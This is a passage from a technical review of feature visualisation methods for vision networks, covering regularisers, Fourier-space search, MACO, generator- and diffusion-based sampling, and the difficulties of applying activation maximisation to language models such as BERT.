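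Class scores have the same problem. Images for "bell pepper" often contain scattered pieces of pepper instead of one whole pepper. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the extra copies from some of their fooling images, the network's confidence often dropped, but only a little. They took this as a sign that the network had learned parts and textures more than the overall shape of objects. But adding another piece of pepper may also be the easiest way to raise the score further, regardless of what the network has learned about whole peppers.

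For an output class, the image can also be optimised to maximise either the raw score or the probability that the network computes from all the scores. If there are two classes and both have a score of 2, each has a probability of 50%. Raising the first score to 6 gives the first class a probability of 98.2%, but so does lowering the second score to −2, which adds no evidence for the first class. Simonyan and colleagues therefore maximised the raw score, and found that maximising the probability gave less striking pictures. Olah and colleagues found the same but mention another possible reason, that the probability is harder to optimise.

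However, an image that maximises the raw score isn't necessarily specific to its class. Nguyen and colleagues' 2019 survey gives the example of the hartebeest, an antelope that looks like an impala. An image that maximises the hartebeest score will probably activate "impala" strongly too, and may not show how the two differ. Maximising the probability favours those differences, so it is better for finding what distinguishes a unit from its neighbours. The raw score is better for finding what is sufficient to activate the unit.

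The target can also be a direction $v$ in activation space, with $f(x) = v \cdot h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the layer's list of activations. Olah and colleagues added the directions of a unit for black-and-white images and a unit for mosaics, and optimizing for the sum produced a black-and-white mosaic. But $v \cdot h$ can be large even when the activations don't point along $v$. If $v$ = (0.8, 0.6), the activations (10, 0) give a value of 8, while (5, 3.75) give 6.25, even though only the second pair points along $v$. A search may therefore drive whichever unit is easiest to drive instead of the combination.

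### Blur and total variation

The squared-length penalty limits extreme pixel values but does not suppress speckle itself. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several more regularisers, including a slight blur of the image at every step. The blur removes speckle unless the derivatives keep rebuilding it, and it preserves broad shapes. But it also softens edges, which are made of fine detail too, so a unit that responds to a sharp edge or a fine texture will look as if it responds to something vague.

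The total variation penalty, which Mahendran and Vedaldi used for inversion, preserves sharp edges better if it sums the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels rather than their squares. In a row of four pixels, a sharp edge (0, 0, 1, 1) and a gradual ramp (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) both have a total difference of 1, while speckle (0, 1, 0, 1) has a total of 3. The penalty therefore removes speckle without favouring the ramp over the edge. With squared differences, the penalty would still be 1 for the edge but only ⅓ for the ramp, so the search would tend to produce soft edges. Total variation also makes images flatter, because it barely penalises areas of uniform colour with clean outlines. These areas can look like deliberately drawn objects.

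Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, noticed that very heavy smoothing tended to produce one blurry object in the middle of the image. They therefore started with heavy smoothing and then sharpened the centre more than the edges. For the class "milk can", this produced a single milk can where other methods produced many fragments. The result is closer to ImageNet photographs, which usually show one object in the middle, but the composition comes from the procedure, so we can't tell from the image whether the network's response depends on the number of milk cans or where they are.

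### Random shifts, scaling and rotation

Another remedy is to shift, scale or rotate the image by a small random amount before each step of the search, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after such changes can grow.

Averaging over shifts suppresses fine noise because the filter's responses to it cancel. For example, a filter with weights (+1, −1) that moves two pixels at a time along a row gives 2 at every position on the pattern +1, −1, +1, −1. When the pattern shifts by one pixel, the filter gives −2 at every position, so the response averages to zero over shifts. A broad shape that covers dozens of pixels hardly changes when it moves by one pixel, so averaging barely changes the response to it.

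Nguyen and colleagues found that random shifts, known as jitter, make pictures crisp but don't correct unnatural colours or stop fragments from repeating. In their tests, total variation gave equally good pictures with or without jitter. Blur worked as well if they combined it with jitter and gradually reduced the blur during the search, so that it shaped the early stages without softening the final image.

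Using the transformations also assumes that small movements shouldn't affect the unit's response. This is reasonable for a unit that responds to dogs. But if a unit responds only to lines within a few degrees of vertical, a search with rotations will favour images that activate it across the whole range of rotations, and the resulting picture may make the unit look more tolerant of rotation than it is.

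### Searching over waves instead of pixels

Any image can be written as a sum of waves, or striped patterns of different widths and orientations, called its Fourier representation. In photographs, the broad waves are much stronger than the fine ones. *Feature Visualization* therefore rescales the waves so that all frequencies have equal energy in a typical image, then searches over their strengths.

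Plain gradient ascent over waves takes a different path from gradient ascent over pixels only because the waves are rescaled. Without rescaling, the paths would be the same, since writing an image as waves only rotates the axes. Suppose an image consists of one broad wave of strength $10u$ and one fine wave of strength $v$, and the unit's activation rises by 1 for every unit of strength in either. The derivative of the activation is then 10 with respect to $u$ and 1 with respect to $v$. With a step size of 0.1, one step raises $u$ by 1, and so the broad wave's strength by 10, but raises the fine wave's strength by only 0.1. The broad wave grows a hundred times as fast, although the unit is equally sensitive to both.

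Mathematicians call this preconditioning. It changes the path of the search but not the location of the maxima. The example with weights (3, 4) has only one maximum, so a preconditioned search would still reach (0.6, 0.8). But the activation of a deep unit has many local maxima, and the path determines which one the search finds. Olah and colleagues couldn't tell whether their method acts as a regulariser or only speeds up the search. The image kept improving as they exponentially increased the number of steps, which suggests that the search is slow and hadn't finished. But the preconditioning still seemed to reduce the fine patterns when all other regularisers were turned off, which suggests that it leads the search to different images.

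They treated colour the same way. The red, green and blue values of a photograph tend to rise and fall together, so they measured these correlations in the training set and searched over independent combinations of the three values. This makes the colours more natural, but some of that naturalness comes from the training photographs rather than the unit.

The full recipe ran for 2,560 steps. At each step the program padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, scaled it up or down by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped off the padding. This combination produced the well-known pictures of GoogLeNet's units.

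### More than one picture for a unit

A clean picture can still be misleading if the unit responds to several kinds of image. Since searches from different random starts often end at similar pictures, running the search again is not much help. The dog-fur example from the introduction relied on a diversity term, which makes a batch of images for the same unit differ from one another. For each image in the batch, Olah and colleagues compute a table $G$ of how strongly each pair of channels $i$ and $j$ in a layer is active together, summed over all positions $p$:

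$$G_{ij} = \sum_p h_i(p)\, h_j(p)$$

They then add to the objective

$$C = -\sum_{m}\sum_{n \neq m} \frac{G^{(m)} \cdot G^{(n)}}{\|G^{(m)}\|\,\|G^{(n)}\|}$$

which is highest when the tables of the different images $m$ and $n$ are least alike. Because the sum over positions discards location, moving the same texture to another corner doesn't count as a difference. For one unit in a late layer of GoogLeNet, this produced several types of ball.

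The diversity term removes the impression that a unit has a single preferred image. But Olah and colleagues warn that forcing the images to differ can introduce unrelated things, such as eyes, and can divide the possibilities in unnatural ways. A viewer might want a football in one image and a golf ball in another, but the term doesn't distinguish between kinds of object, so the batch may mix them. If something appears in only one image of the batch, it's hard to tell whether it came from the unit or the diversity term.

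*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* uses photographs to create varied starting images for the search. For a class such as "bell pepper", Nguyen and colleagues took the roughly 1,300 training photographs and recorded the activations each produced in a late layer. They compressed these activations to two dimensions, grouped the points into ten clusters, and averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster. Each blurry average was the starting image for one search. The results included a single red pepper on white, several yellow ones, and green ones on the plant. For "grocery store", they included rows of produce, a shop front, and a scene with a cashier.

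For each hidden unit, they clustered the 1,000 photographs, out of 50,000, that activated it most. They call the kinds of image a unit responds to its facets. Units in the first two layers had no noticeably different facets, and variety increased from the third layer on. In the fully connected hidden layers, the method often failed. One unit responded to turtles, scuba divers, sharks, human faces and trucks, but the search produced something like a turtle with goggles from every starting image. Even for the "ostrich" output unit, the photographs that activated it most strongly included other animals, and a search that started from an average of mostly wild dogs, cows and giraffes still produced ostriches. So a unit may respond to several kinds of thing even if all the pictures computed for it look alike.

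The starting image also supplies colours and layout. Nguyen and colleagues concluded from their more coherent pictures that classifiers do learn the global structure of objects, contrary to what the fooling images had suggested. They did observe that the search often produced new objects at a different size instead of following outlines in the average image. But they also say that the average image may help by providing some global structure. Given that possibility, the coherence of the pictures is weak evidence about the network.

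### DeepDream

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, applied the search to a whole layer at once. The technique became famous as DeepDream. It usually starts from a photograph and maximises the sum of the squares of all the layer's activations:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i,p} h_i(p)^2$$

Squaring the activations explains the strange results. The derivative of $h^2$ is $2h$ times the derivative of $h$, so a neuron with an activation of 3 has thirty times as much influence on the next step as an equally sensitive neuron with an activation of 0.1. Each step strengthens features that the layer already detects faintly in the photograph, which raises the corresponding activations and increases their influence further. If part of a cloud slightly activates units that respond to birds, a detailed bird eventually appears in the sky. Early layers produce strokes and simple ornaments, and later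 ones produce whole objects. Mostly animals appeared because the network had trained mostly on images of animals.

DeepDream gives a rough idea of the level of abstraction in a layer, but it is limited as a way to study individual units because thousands of neurons contribute to the picture. The picture also depends on the starting photograph. Mordvintsev and colleagues found, for example, that horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, and leaves with birds and insects.

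### Fixing the magnitudes

The method from *Feature Visualization* works less well on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used it to make an image for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in a vision transformer. On average, these images had much more of their energy in fine waves than photographs do. The rescaling slows the growth of fine waves but doesn't prevent it, and in very deep networks they apparently still build up. Fel and colleagues didn't see this excess in older networks such as VGG.

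Their alternative, MACO, takes the decision about fine waves away from the search. Every wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its bright stripes fall. MACO fixes all the magnitudes $r$ at their average over ImageNet photographs and searches only over the phases $\varphi$:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\!\left(r\, e^{i\varphi}\right), \qquad \varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi f(x)$$

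where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image. People recognise objects mainly by the phases, so the search keeps control of what matters most to a viewer. It also needs only two random changes per step, added noise and a crop that covers about a quarter of the image on average.

Fel and colleagues showed images for 500 classes to six other classifiers. For images from a ResNet, these classifiers recognised the intended class 82 to 97% of the time with MACO and 20 to 64% with the older recipe. For images from a standard vision transformer, the figures were 48 to 84% with MACO and 25 to 62% with the older recipe. MACO's images were also closer to photographs on two distance measures, though this is less impressive because the method copies its magnitudes from photographs.

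The added realism lowers the activation. When Fel and colleagues removed the crops and then the noise, the class score rose from about 5 to 8 and then to nearly 12, while the images became less like photographs. The images they recommend therefore reach less than half the score that the same search can reach without crops or noise, so they do not literally maximise the unit.

A fixed magnitude spectrum also rules out the ideal image for some units. If a unit responds best to a fine, regular grating, its ideal image has nearly all its energy in one wave, and MACO can't produce that image. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a picture may have to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal some of what a network has learned, including misleading cues. Fixing the magnitudes also fixes the total contrast, so the search can't leave the background blank. To reduce the distraction, MACO averages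 the derivatives over the whole search and makes the areas that mattered little transparent.

The newer method, MACO, is not always better. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph and changes it to activate a unit of GoogLeNet more strongly. With the magnitudes fixed at those of the photograph, MACO gave slightly noisier pictures with less contrast than the older method, apparently because the constraint was too tight. The paper therefore kept the older method for GoogLeNet.

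### Vision transformers and sparse autoencoder latents

Fel and colleagues write that the older method fails on modern architectures no matter how many transformations one adds. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) nevertheless used a Fourier search with random transformations on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, including the families Fel and colleagues had tested. For the class "ladybug", all four networks gave red and black spotted patterns, though the transformer's were more diffuse and had no clear boundaries.

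The disagreement is smaller than it looks. In Fel and colleagues' own test, other classifiers recognised a fair number of the older recipe's images, so the recipe puts some of the right features into the picture. Zhu and Cangelosi judged their pictures by eye, and red spots are easy to find when the viewer knows the class is "ladybug". They attribute the diffuse look to the transformer's architecture, which combines information from all parts of the image at every layer. But the excess of fine waves that Fel and colleagues measured could also make pictures look diffuse, in which case the search would be the cause, and viewers can't tell which explanation is right by comparing the pictures by eye.

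Transformers don't have channels in the same sense as convolutional networks, so researchers have to choose a substitute. Zhu and Cangelosi took one number from each patch's vector and combined these numbers across all patches. The resulting images showed dots, lines and stripes for the first two layers, and complex patterns covering the whole image by the fifth. They describe these patterns as signs of emerging objects, which is a generous reading of pictures that are hard to name.

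Sparse autoencoder latents are a newer target. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the last pooled layer of ResNet-18, a small convolutional network that distinguished ten classes. Flovik then optimised an image to maximise a latent that was strongly active for golf balls. The image changed from noise to circular shapes, then to objects with a golf ball's dimpled texture.

This shows that the method can work on a latent, but it was an easy case. The layer comes directly before the class scores, and in this network each class had one dominant latent, so the picture is close to an ordinary class visualisation. Middle-layer latents that don't correspond to any class are harder, because nobody knows in advance what the picture should show. For the latents of a vision transformer, Flovik reports heat maps over photographs.

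## Letting a trained image generator supply the realism

MACO matches photographs in only one property, the average strength of each wave. An image generator trained on photographs contains far more information about them, such as where the eyes go on a face and what usually stands behind a car. If the search can choose only among a generator's outputs, most candidates will look realistic, and the researcher doesn't need a separate regulariser for every way an image can look wrong. But some of what the picture shows may then come from the generator's training photographs rather than from what the unit responds to.

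### Searching a generator's code

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, reused the decoder that Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained with three losses. In inversion the decoder's input, a code of 4,096 activations from the first fully connected layer, comes from a photograph. Here there is no photograph, and the search looks for a code $y$ whose image $G(y)$ activates the unit:

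$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \left[\, f(G(y)) - \lambda \|y\| \,\right]$$

The chain rule carries the derivatives from the unit back through the image to the code, and the weights of both networks stay frozen. Nguyen and colleagues also kept each number in the code within the range that photographs usually produce. This improved the images a lot, presumably because the generator had not been trained on codes outside that range.

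When Nguyen and colleagues used codes from convolutional layers instead of fully connected ones, the images filled with repeated fragments. Each number in a convolutional code controls only a small patch, so nothing determines whether the whole image should contain one robin or four. A number in a fully connected code affects the whole image. Some of the coherence therefore comes from the choice of code, but they concluded that even a classifier's last layer captures the global structure of objects.

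They tested whether that structure came from the generator. They trained three new classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 classes of altered images. The alterations were shuffled quarters for the first classifier, swapped colour channels for the second, and blurring for the third. With the same generator, the pictures for the altered classes were cut up, wrongly coloured or blurred, while those for the ordinary classes often looked normal. So the generator doesn't force every picture to look like a photograph. But these are coarse properties of a whole image, so the test provides little evidence about individual objects within it.

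Nguyen and colleagues argue that if an image computed for a "lawn mower" unit contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit responds to grass. That inference is reasonable when the image is optimized from noise. But as in the bird-and-branch problem, a generator trained on photographs, in which mowers usually stand on grass, may produce grass along with any mower.

The pictures also got worse as the network under study became less like the one the generator had learned to invert. They were worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for a ResNet. An unclear picture may therefore be due to the mismatch between the two networks, or to the greater depth of the network under study, which Nguyen and colleagues mention as another possibility.

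### Many images instead of one

The images for a given unit tended to share one composition. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, the search kept returning a close-up of a single plant against green, much like the photographs that activate the unit most, although photographs of cardoons in general vary more. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, therefore proposed sampling images instead of looking for the best one. If $p(x)$ is the probability of an image and $p(y \mid x)$ is the classifier's probability for class $y$, the images to sample are those with high $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, and each step is

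$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \nabla \log p(x_t) + \epsilon_2 \nabla \log p(y \mid x_t) + \text{noise}$$

The first term makes the image more natural, whatever its class, the second moves it towards the class, and the noise keeps the search from settling on a single image. Older methods are special cases. For example, dropping both the first term and the noise gives the unconstrained search that produces fooling images.

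Nobody can calculate $p(x)$ for photographs, but a network trained to remove noise gives an estimate of its slope. If the network turns $x$ into a cleaner image $R(x)$, the difference $R(x) - x$ points towards more probable images. In practice, the search again ran over codes, and the version that produced the best images used noise with a standard deviation of only $10^{-17}$, so it was almost deterministic. Still, the images varied much more. Those for an AlexNet unit that earlier work had called a face detector included human faces, dog faces, and things that barely resemble faces, such as the windows of a house.

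### Searching for a prompt

Text-to-image diffusion models can draw a much wider range of things. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, kept such a model frozen and searched over its prompt $t$:

$$t^* = \arg\max_t \; \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\, f(G(z, t)) \,\right]$$

Here $z$ is the random noise from which the model makes an image. The search adjusts the vectors that normally encode words, and the result, called a soft prompt, needn't correspond to any words. The search draws new noise at every step, because a prompt tuned to one noise pattern would work only for that pattern.

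This method produced flowers for the class "bee", while the 2016 generator produced bees. It also produced the American flag for "flagpole", and dogs, snow and trees for "dog sled". Pennisi and colleagues argue that the older generator is confined to its training images and so hides what the classifier relies on. That may be right, and the images are evidence that flowers can raise the bee score. But a classifier can respond to both bees and flowers, so the two results don't contradict each other. Pennisi and colleagues also admit that the search is unstable, and that from some starting points it gets stuck and gives unclear images.

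*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for a prompt made of actual words, which people can read, unlike a soft prompt. BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, completes a sentence with blanks in it. The search adjusts a few vectors placed in front of the sentence, which changes the words BERT picks. Choosing a word is all-or-nothing and has no useful derivative, so *DEXTER* uses the Gumbel-softmax, a standard approximation that has one.

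The DEXTER paper compared prompts on 30 ImageNet classes by generating 100 images per class and counting how many the classifier assigned to that class. DEXTER's prompts averaged 75, and the class name alone averaged 65. For the 15 classes where the classifier relies on the object itself, the class name did almost as well as DEXTER's prompts (86 against 88). Nearly all of the gain came from the 15 classes where it relies on something incidental, such as the background (43 for the class name, 63 for DEXTER's prompts). So an off-the-shelf generator can often activate a class unit without any search for a prompt. Hidden units are the more interesting case, since they have no class name to use as a prompt.

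### Matching photographs without a generator

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) object to generators because it is unclear which parts of the picture come from the network and which from the generative model. Their method searches over pixels again, but the goal is now an image whose activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images. The reference images for a class are random photographs of that class, and those for a hidden unit are the patches of photographs that activate it most.

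The comparison matches sorted activations. Suppose a channel has activations 0, 1, 5 and 2 at four positions in a reference photograph, and 4, 9, 8 and 7 in the current image. The smallest value in the image should match the smallest in the photograph, and so on, so the targets for the image are 0, 5, 2 and 1. The search reduces the average squared error, which here is (16 + 16 + 36 + 36)/4 = 26. Sorting ignores where each value occurs, so the image doesn't have to copy the photograph's layout. But an image full of eyes would have too many high values in the eye channel, so the loss discourages the repetition that activation maximisation rewards.

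Matching everything in the reference images would also reproduce their backgrounds. For hidden units, Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributed to the unit under study. In their example, one channel responds strongly to an animal's ears in a photograph and another to the background, but only the first is relevant to a unit that detects ears.

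A ResNet-50 assigned the right class to 99.9% of VITAL's pictures, compared with 29.4% of MACO's. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, identified 66.6% of VITAL's pictures, 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. For one vision transformer, CLIP identified VITAL's pictures slightly more often than photographs (68.2% against 64.8%). The low figures for MACO are hard to reconcile with Fel and colleagues' own test, in which other classifiers recognised most of MACO's pictures from a ResNet. Görgün and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, so different settings may explain part of the discrepancy.

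They also asked 58 people to rate how well a picture fitted a given class name, to rate how well it matched photographs that strongly activate a hidden unit, and to describe a picture in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. In the description task, which gives people the fewest hints, the median similarity between the description and the true class was more than 0.2 higher than for the other methods. The second task favours VITAL, because people compared its pictures with the kind of image that the method had matched.

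VITAL does not use a generator, but it still depends on photographs. If all the reference patches for a unit show a bird on a branch, VITAL relies on the relevance scores to leave out the branch, and those scores are estimates too.

### A distribution of images

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, return to sampling. They ask how natural images would have to change for a unit to be more active on average. Let $p(x)$ be the distribution of natural images and $s(x)$ the activation. Among all distributions $q$ whose average activation is at least some target, they choose the one closest to $p$, with distance measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

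$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_x q(x) \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier $\beta$ for the activation target, gives

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

The formula weights each image's natural probability by $e^{\beta s(x)}$, so images that activate the unit more strongly get more weight, and $\beta$ sets how strong this effect is. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* uses a formula of the same form, with the classifier's probability in place of $e^{\beta s(x)}$.

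Suppose there are only three kinds of image, with natural probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and activations 0, 2 and 4. With $\beta = 1$:

| Kind of image | Natural probability | Activation | $p\,e^{s}$ | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.90 | 0 | 0.900 | 42.6% |
| Uncommon | 0.09 | 2 | 0.665 | 31.5% |
| Rare | 0.01 | 4 | 0.546 | 25.9% |

Pure maximisation would show only the rare kind, so a viewer wouldn't learn that the uncommon kind also activates the unit. But at $\beta = 1$ the largest share of samples doesn't activate the unit at all, so that value is rather low for an explanation. With $\beta = 2$ the shares become 2.5%, 13.8% and 83.7%, and as $\beta$ grows further the result approaches pure maximisation.

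Weighting gives a spread of images that changes smoothly with $\beta$, whereas keeping every image above an activation cut-off can change the mix abruptly. With a cut-off of 1.9, 90% of the remaining images are of the uncommon kind, but with a cut-off of 2.1 they are all of the rare kind. Weighting also stays closer to the natural distribution. With $\beta \approx 1.2$, it reaches an average activation of 2.2 with a divergence of 1.5, while the images above 1.9 have the same average and a divergence of 2.3.

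Zhou and colleagues also object to showing any single best image, because in high dimensions the most probable image can be very unlike a typical one. For example, if the images are pure noise, with each of Tiny VGG's 12,288 input numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most probable image is all zeros, a flat grey. But almost every image drawn has a length close to $\sqrt{12{,}288} \approx 111$, and by their bound the chance of a length below half that is less than $e^{-1728}$. Maximising $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$ likewise finds the most probable image under a distribution proportional to $e^{s(x) - \lambda R(x)}$, and Zhou and colleagues expect that image to be just as untypical. The noise example shows that this can happen, but not how badly it affects a particular unit.

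### The guidance step

EnergyDPS, their sampling method, uses a diffusion model trained on ImageNet without any text. At each denoising step $i$, the model predicts the final clean image $\hat{x}_0$ from the current noisy image $x_i$ and takes its ordinary step to a slightly cleaner image $x'_{i-1}$. EnergyDPS then computes the unit's activation on the predicted clean image and adds a push in the direction that raises it:

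$$x_{i-1} = x'_{i-1} + \zeta_i\, \beta\, \nabla_{x_i} s(\hat{x}_0)$$

where $\zeta_i$ is a step size. The method needs no further training and works for any unit whose activation has derivatives. An image takes 96 seconds on a fast graphics processor, compared with 48 for MACO and 217 for DiffExplainer.

Zhou and colleagues prove that a sampler of this kind would sample from exactly $q$ if it applied the right correction at every noise level. Computing that correction isn't feasible, because it requires averaging $e^{\beta s}$ over all the clean images that could lie behind the noisy one. EnergyDPS instead uses the activation on one predicted image. Early in the process, that prediction is a blurred average of possible images and, as with the averaging decoders, may activate the unit differently than those images would. In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues also switched off the push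 whenever the activation passed a preset cap. Because of both the approximation and the cap, the samples follow $q$ only roughly.

They did check that stronger guidance moves the samples steadily further from the unguided ones, as it should. But this doesn't show that different kinds of image appear in the right proportions, which is the main thing the formula is supposed to ensure.

The photographs that most activated one sparse autoencoder latent pointed to tennis. Generated images with lower activations mostly showed green courts and painted lines, often without a ball. As the activation rose, a tennis ball became prominent and the surroundings varied more. A viewer who saw only the images with the highest activations would probably conclude that the latent responds to tennis balls and miss its response to courts.

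### What the raters saw

For their main comparison, Zhou and colleagues studied 100 randomly chosen latents with high activations, taken from a transcoder (a variant of the sparse autoencoder) at an intermediate layer of a DINOv3 image encoder. They tuned each method to reach about the same activation as the four strongest photographs, so the raters saw strongly activating images from all three methods, not the full range of activations that makes the tennis case informative.

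Four people and two AI models looked at grids of four images without knowing which method had produced them. They wrote a short description of what the images in each grid had in common and scored how clear the shared concept was, from 1 (none visible) to 4 (very clear).

| Method | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 2.77 | 1.97 | 1.02 | 2.31 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
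| DiffExplainer | 1.77 | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.31 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 2.90 | 2.31 | 3.57 | 2.73 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

Zhou and colleagues report human means of 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, but these match the averages of only the first three people. With all four, the means are 2.88, 2.02 and 1.79, which puts MACO ahead of DiffExplainer and leaves EnergyDPS well in front. All six raters put EnergyDPS first, though its lead over MACO ranged from 0.13 points for the first person to 2.55 for the third. With so few people, I would trust the finding that EnergyDPS leads more than the size of its lead.

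The raters judged clarity, but nobody tested whether their descriptions were correct. Their descriptions of EnergyDPS images agreed slightly more than their descriptions of images from the other methods, but people can agree on a wrong description if the images all contain the same misleading object. Testing correctness would require using the descriptions to predict how strongly new images activate the latent.

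### Prior or unit

An image prior affects the picture whether a researcher writes it by hand or a generator learns it. A weak prior leaves fine noise and repeated fragments that make the picture hard to read, while a strong one removes them but may add details that the unit never responded to. I think Zhou and colleagues are right that hand-written regularisers mix what the unit responds to with what the researcher prefers, and that Görgün and colleagues are right to say much the same about generators.

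The case against prompts is more specific. Zhou and colleagues call the prompt an information bottleneck, because many latents respond to textures or shapes that are hard to put into words. Let $q^*$ be the ideal weighted distribution and $q$ any distribution that a prompt can produce with at least the same average activation. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(q^*\,\|\,p) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)$$

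If no prompt can reproduce $q^*$, the prompted images must lie further from natural images than necessary. But the inequality holds for any restriction on $q$, and it doesn't give the size of the loss for prompts.

The experiments suggest that much is lost when prompts are limited to real words. For one latent, DEXTER's best result had an activation of 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. Carnemolla and colleagues' own study of 100 online participants also suggests this. Participants more often matched DEXTER's images to a classifier's focus by meaning and context, and DiffExplainer's by shape, texture and colour. DiffExplainer's soft prompts are less restricted. It reached an average activation of 15.3 on the 100 latents, close to EnergyDPS's 16.2, so its problem there was the content of the images rather than a failure to activate the latents.

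In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues guided the sampler with both a latent and a text description of a great white shark. As they increased the weight of the text, the images changed completely, while the latent's activation stayed between about 16 and 18. They present this as a warning against adding a second objective, but it also means that very different images can activate a latent about equally strongly. Something other than the latent must then determine which image appears, and in ordinary use of EnergyDPS that is the diffusion model.

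Zhou and colleagues also replaced the ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 pictures of faces. One automatic score of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and another barely moved (6.78 to 6.74). They conclude that a narrow prior can distort explanations. I find it more striking that the scores fell so little. EnergyDPS still beat MACO on both, even though a face model is an odd choice for explaining latents that seem to respond to wings or mesh. The scores evidently measure how good an image looks and are little help in judging whether it describes the latent.

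Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior can favour plausible pictures and miss "non-natural but model-relevant evidence". In the formula, a fourth kind of image that never occurs in nature would have probability 0, so its share of the samples would be 0 however strongly it activated the unit. For the earlier unit that computes $3x_1 + 4x_2$, the second pixel is 0 in every natural image, so exact sampling from $q$ would never reveal the larger weight. That is fine for studying what the unit does with photographs, but it would hide the inputs that someone looking for fooling images needs to find.

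## Why images came first, and what happens with text

All of the searches so far change an image by small amounts, in a direction given by the network's derivatives, which can't be done with text. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, point out that a pixel can move gradually from green to red, but nothing lies between the words "green" and "red". Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, also attribute the lack of success with feature visualisation on language models to the discreteness of text. This is the usual explanation for why the methods were developed on photographs, and it is only partly right.

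### Continuous inputs

Zhu and Cangelosi note that the search works on any network whose activations have derivatives with respect to the input, so it isn't limited to images. It can be used on sound because a recording is also a list of numbers. *Towards Debugging Deep Neural Networks by Generating Speech Utterances* (2019) applied plain gradient ascent to a speech network, and took the difference between the starting input and the result to isolate what the search had changed. The method needed no adaptation, but synthetic sounds have never been nearly as common as synthetic images, probably partly because a person has to listen to a sound from beginning to end. The speech metamers also showed that an input can match a network's late activations and still sound like noise.

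A language model first replaces each token, a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, with a vector called its embedding. After that step, it works with continuous numbers too. DiffExplainer's soft prompts are made of what *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) calls soft tokens. Gradient ascent works on these just as it does on pixels, but the result is hard for a person to read.

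In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023), Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues measured how far such results are from words. They optimised a one-word input for each of 924 neurons in BERT, without requiring it to be a real word. These inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with an average of 1.28 for each neuron's best real word. The optimised vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.124 to their nearest words, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 with "couch" and 0.15 with "unit". The nearest words for one neuron were "swollen", "triassic" and "skate". For 99.7% of the neurons, the nearest word was not the word that activated the neuron most.

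Baeumel and colleagues conclude that words use only about 3% of a neuron's potential, which makes it doubtful that an explanation in words can be faithful. But the optimised vectors may be the textual equivalent of noise images. BERT never receives soft tokens in ordinary use, so training has done little to shape its response to them, as with the second pixel that was 0 in every natural image. Single words are also a weak comparison, since a neuron might need a whole phrase before it responds strongly.

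Interpreting soft tokens by their nearest words is unreliable, even when the tokens do something useful. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) reports soft prompts that performed within 2% of the best ones on a task, although their nearest words spelled out an arbitrary text, such as the definition of a contradictory task. The effect was stronger in larger models.

### Small errors and quick looks

A program that saves an image rounds each colour value to one of 256 levels, which changes it by at most 0.2% of the full range. Replacing one of Baeumel and colleagues' vectors with the nearest word's vector rotates it by about 83 degrees. So images tolerate small errors much better than text does, though adversarial examples show that this tolerance depends partly on the viewer.

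Neighbouring words don't guide a search towards higher activation either. Bäuerle and Wexler found a BERT neuron that the word "for" activated strongly in a particular sentence. None of the words they displayed as closest to "for" in embedding space was among the thirty that activated the neuron most. A search that follows rising activation will have trouble finding an isolated peak like this.

Pictures are also quick to take in. In the metamer experiments, 300 milliseconds was enough for viewers to recognize most photographs, but it is too short to read a dozen words. A quick impression can be wrong, though, as in the dog-fur example. Text is easier to check because its parts are already separate. Thompson and colleagues tried 32 replacements for each token in a prompt and recorded how far the activation fell. Researchers have no equally clean way to remove part of a synthetic image, such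 as a dog's eyes.

### Recovering a text exactly

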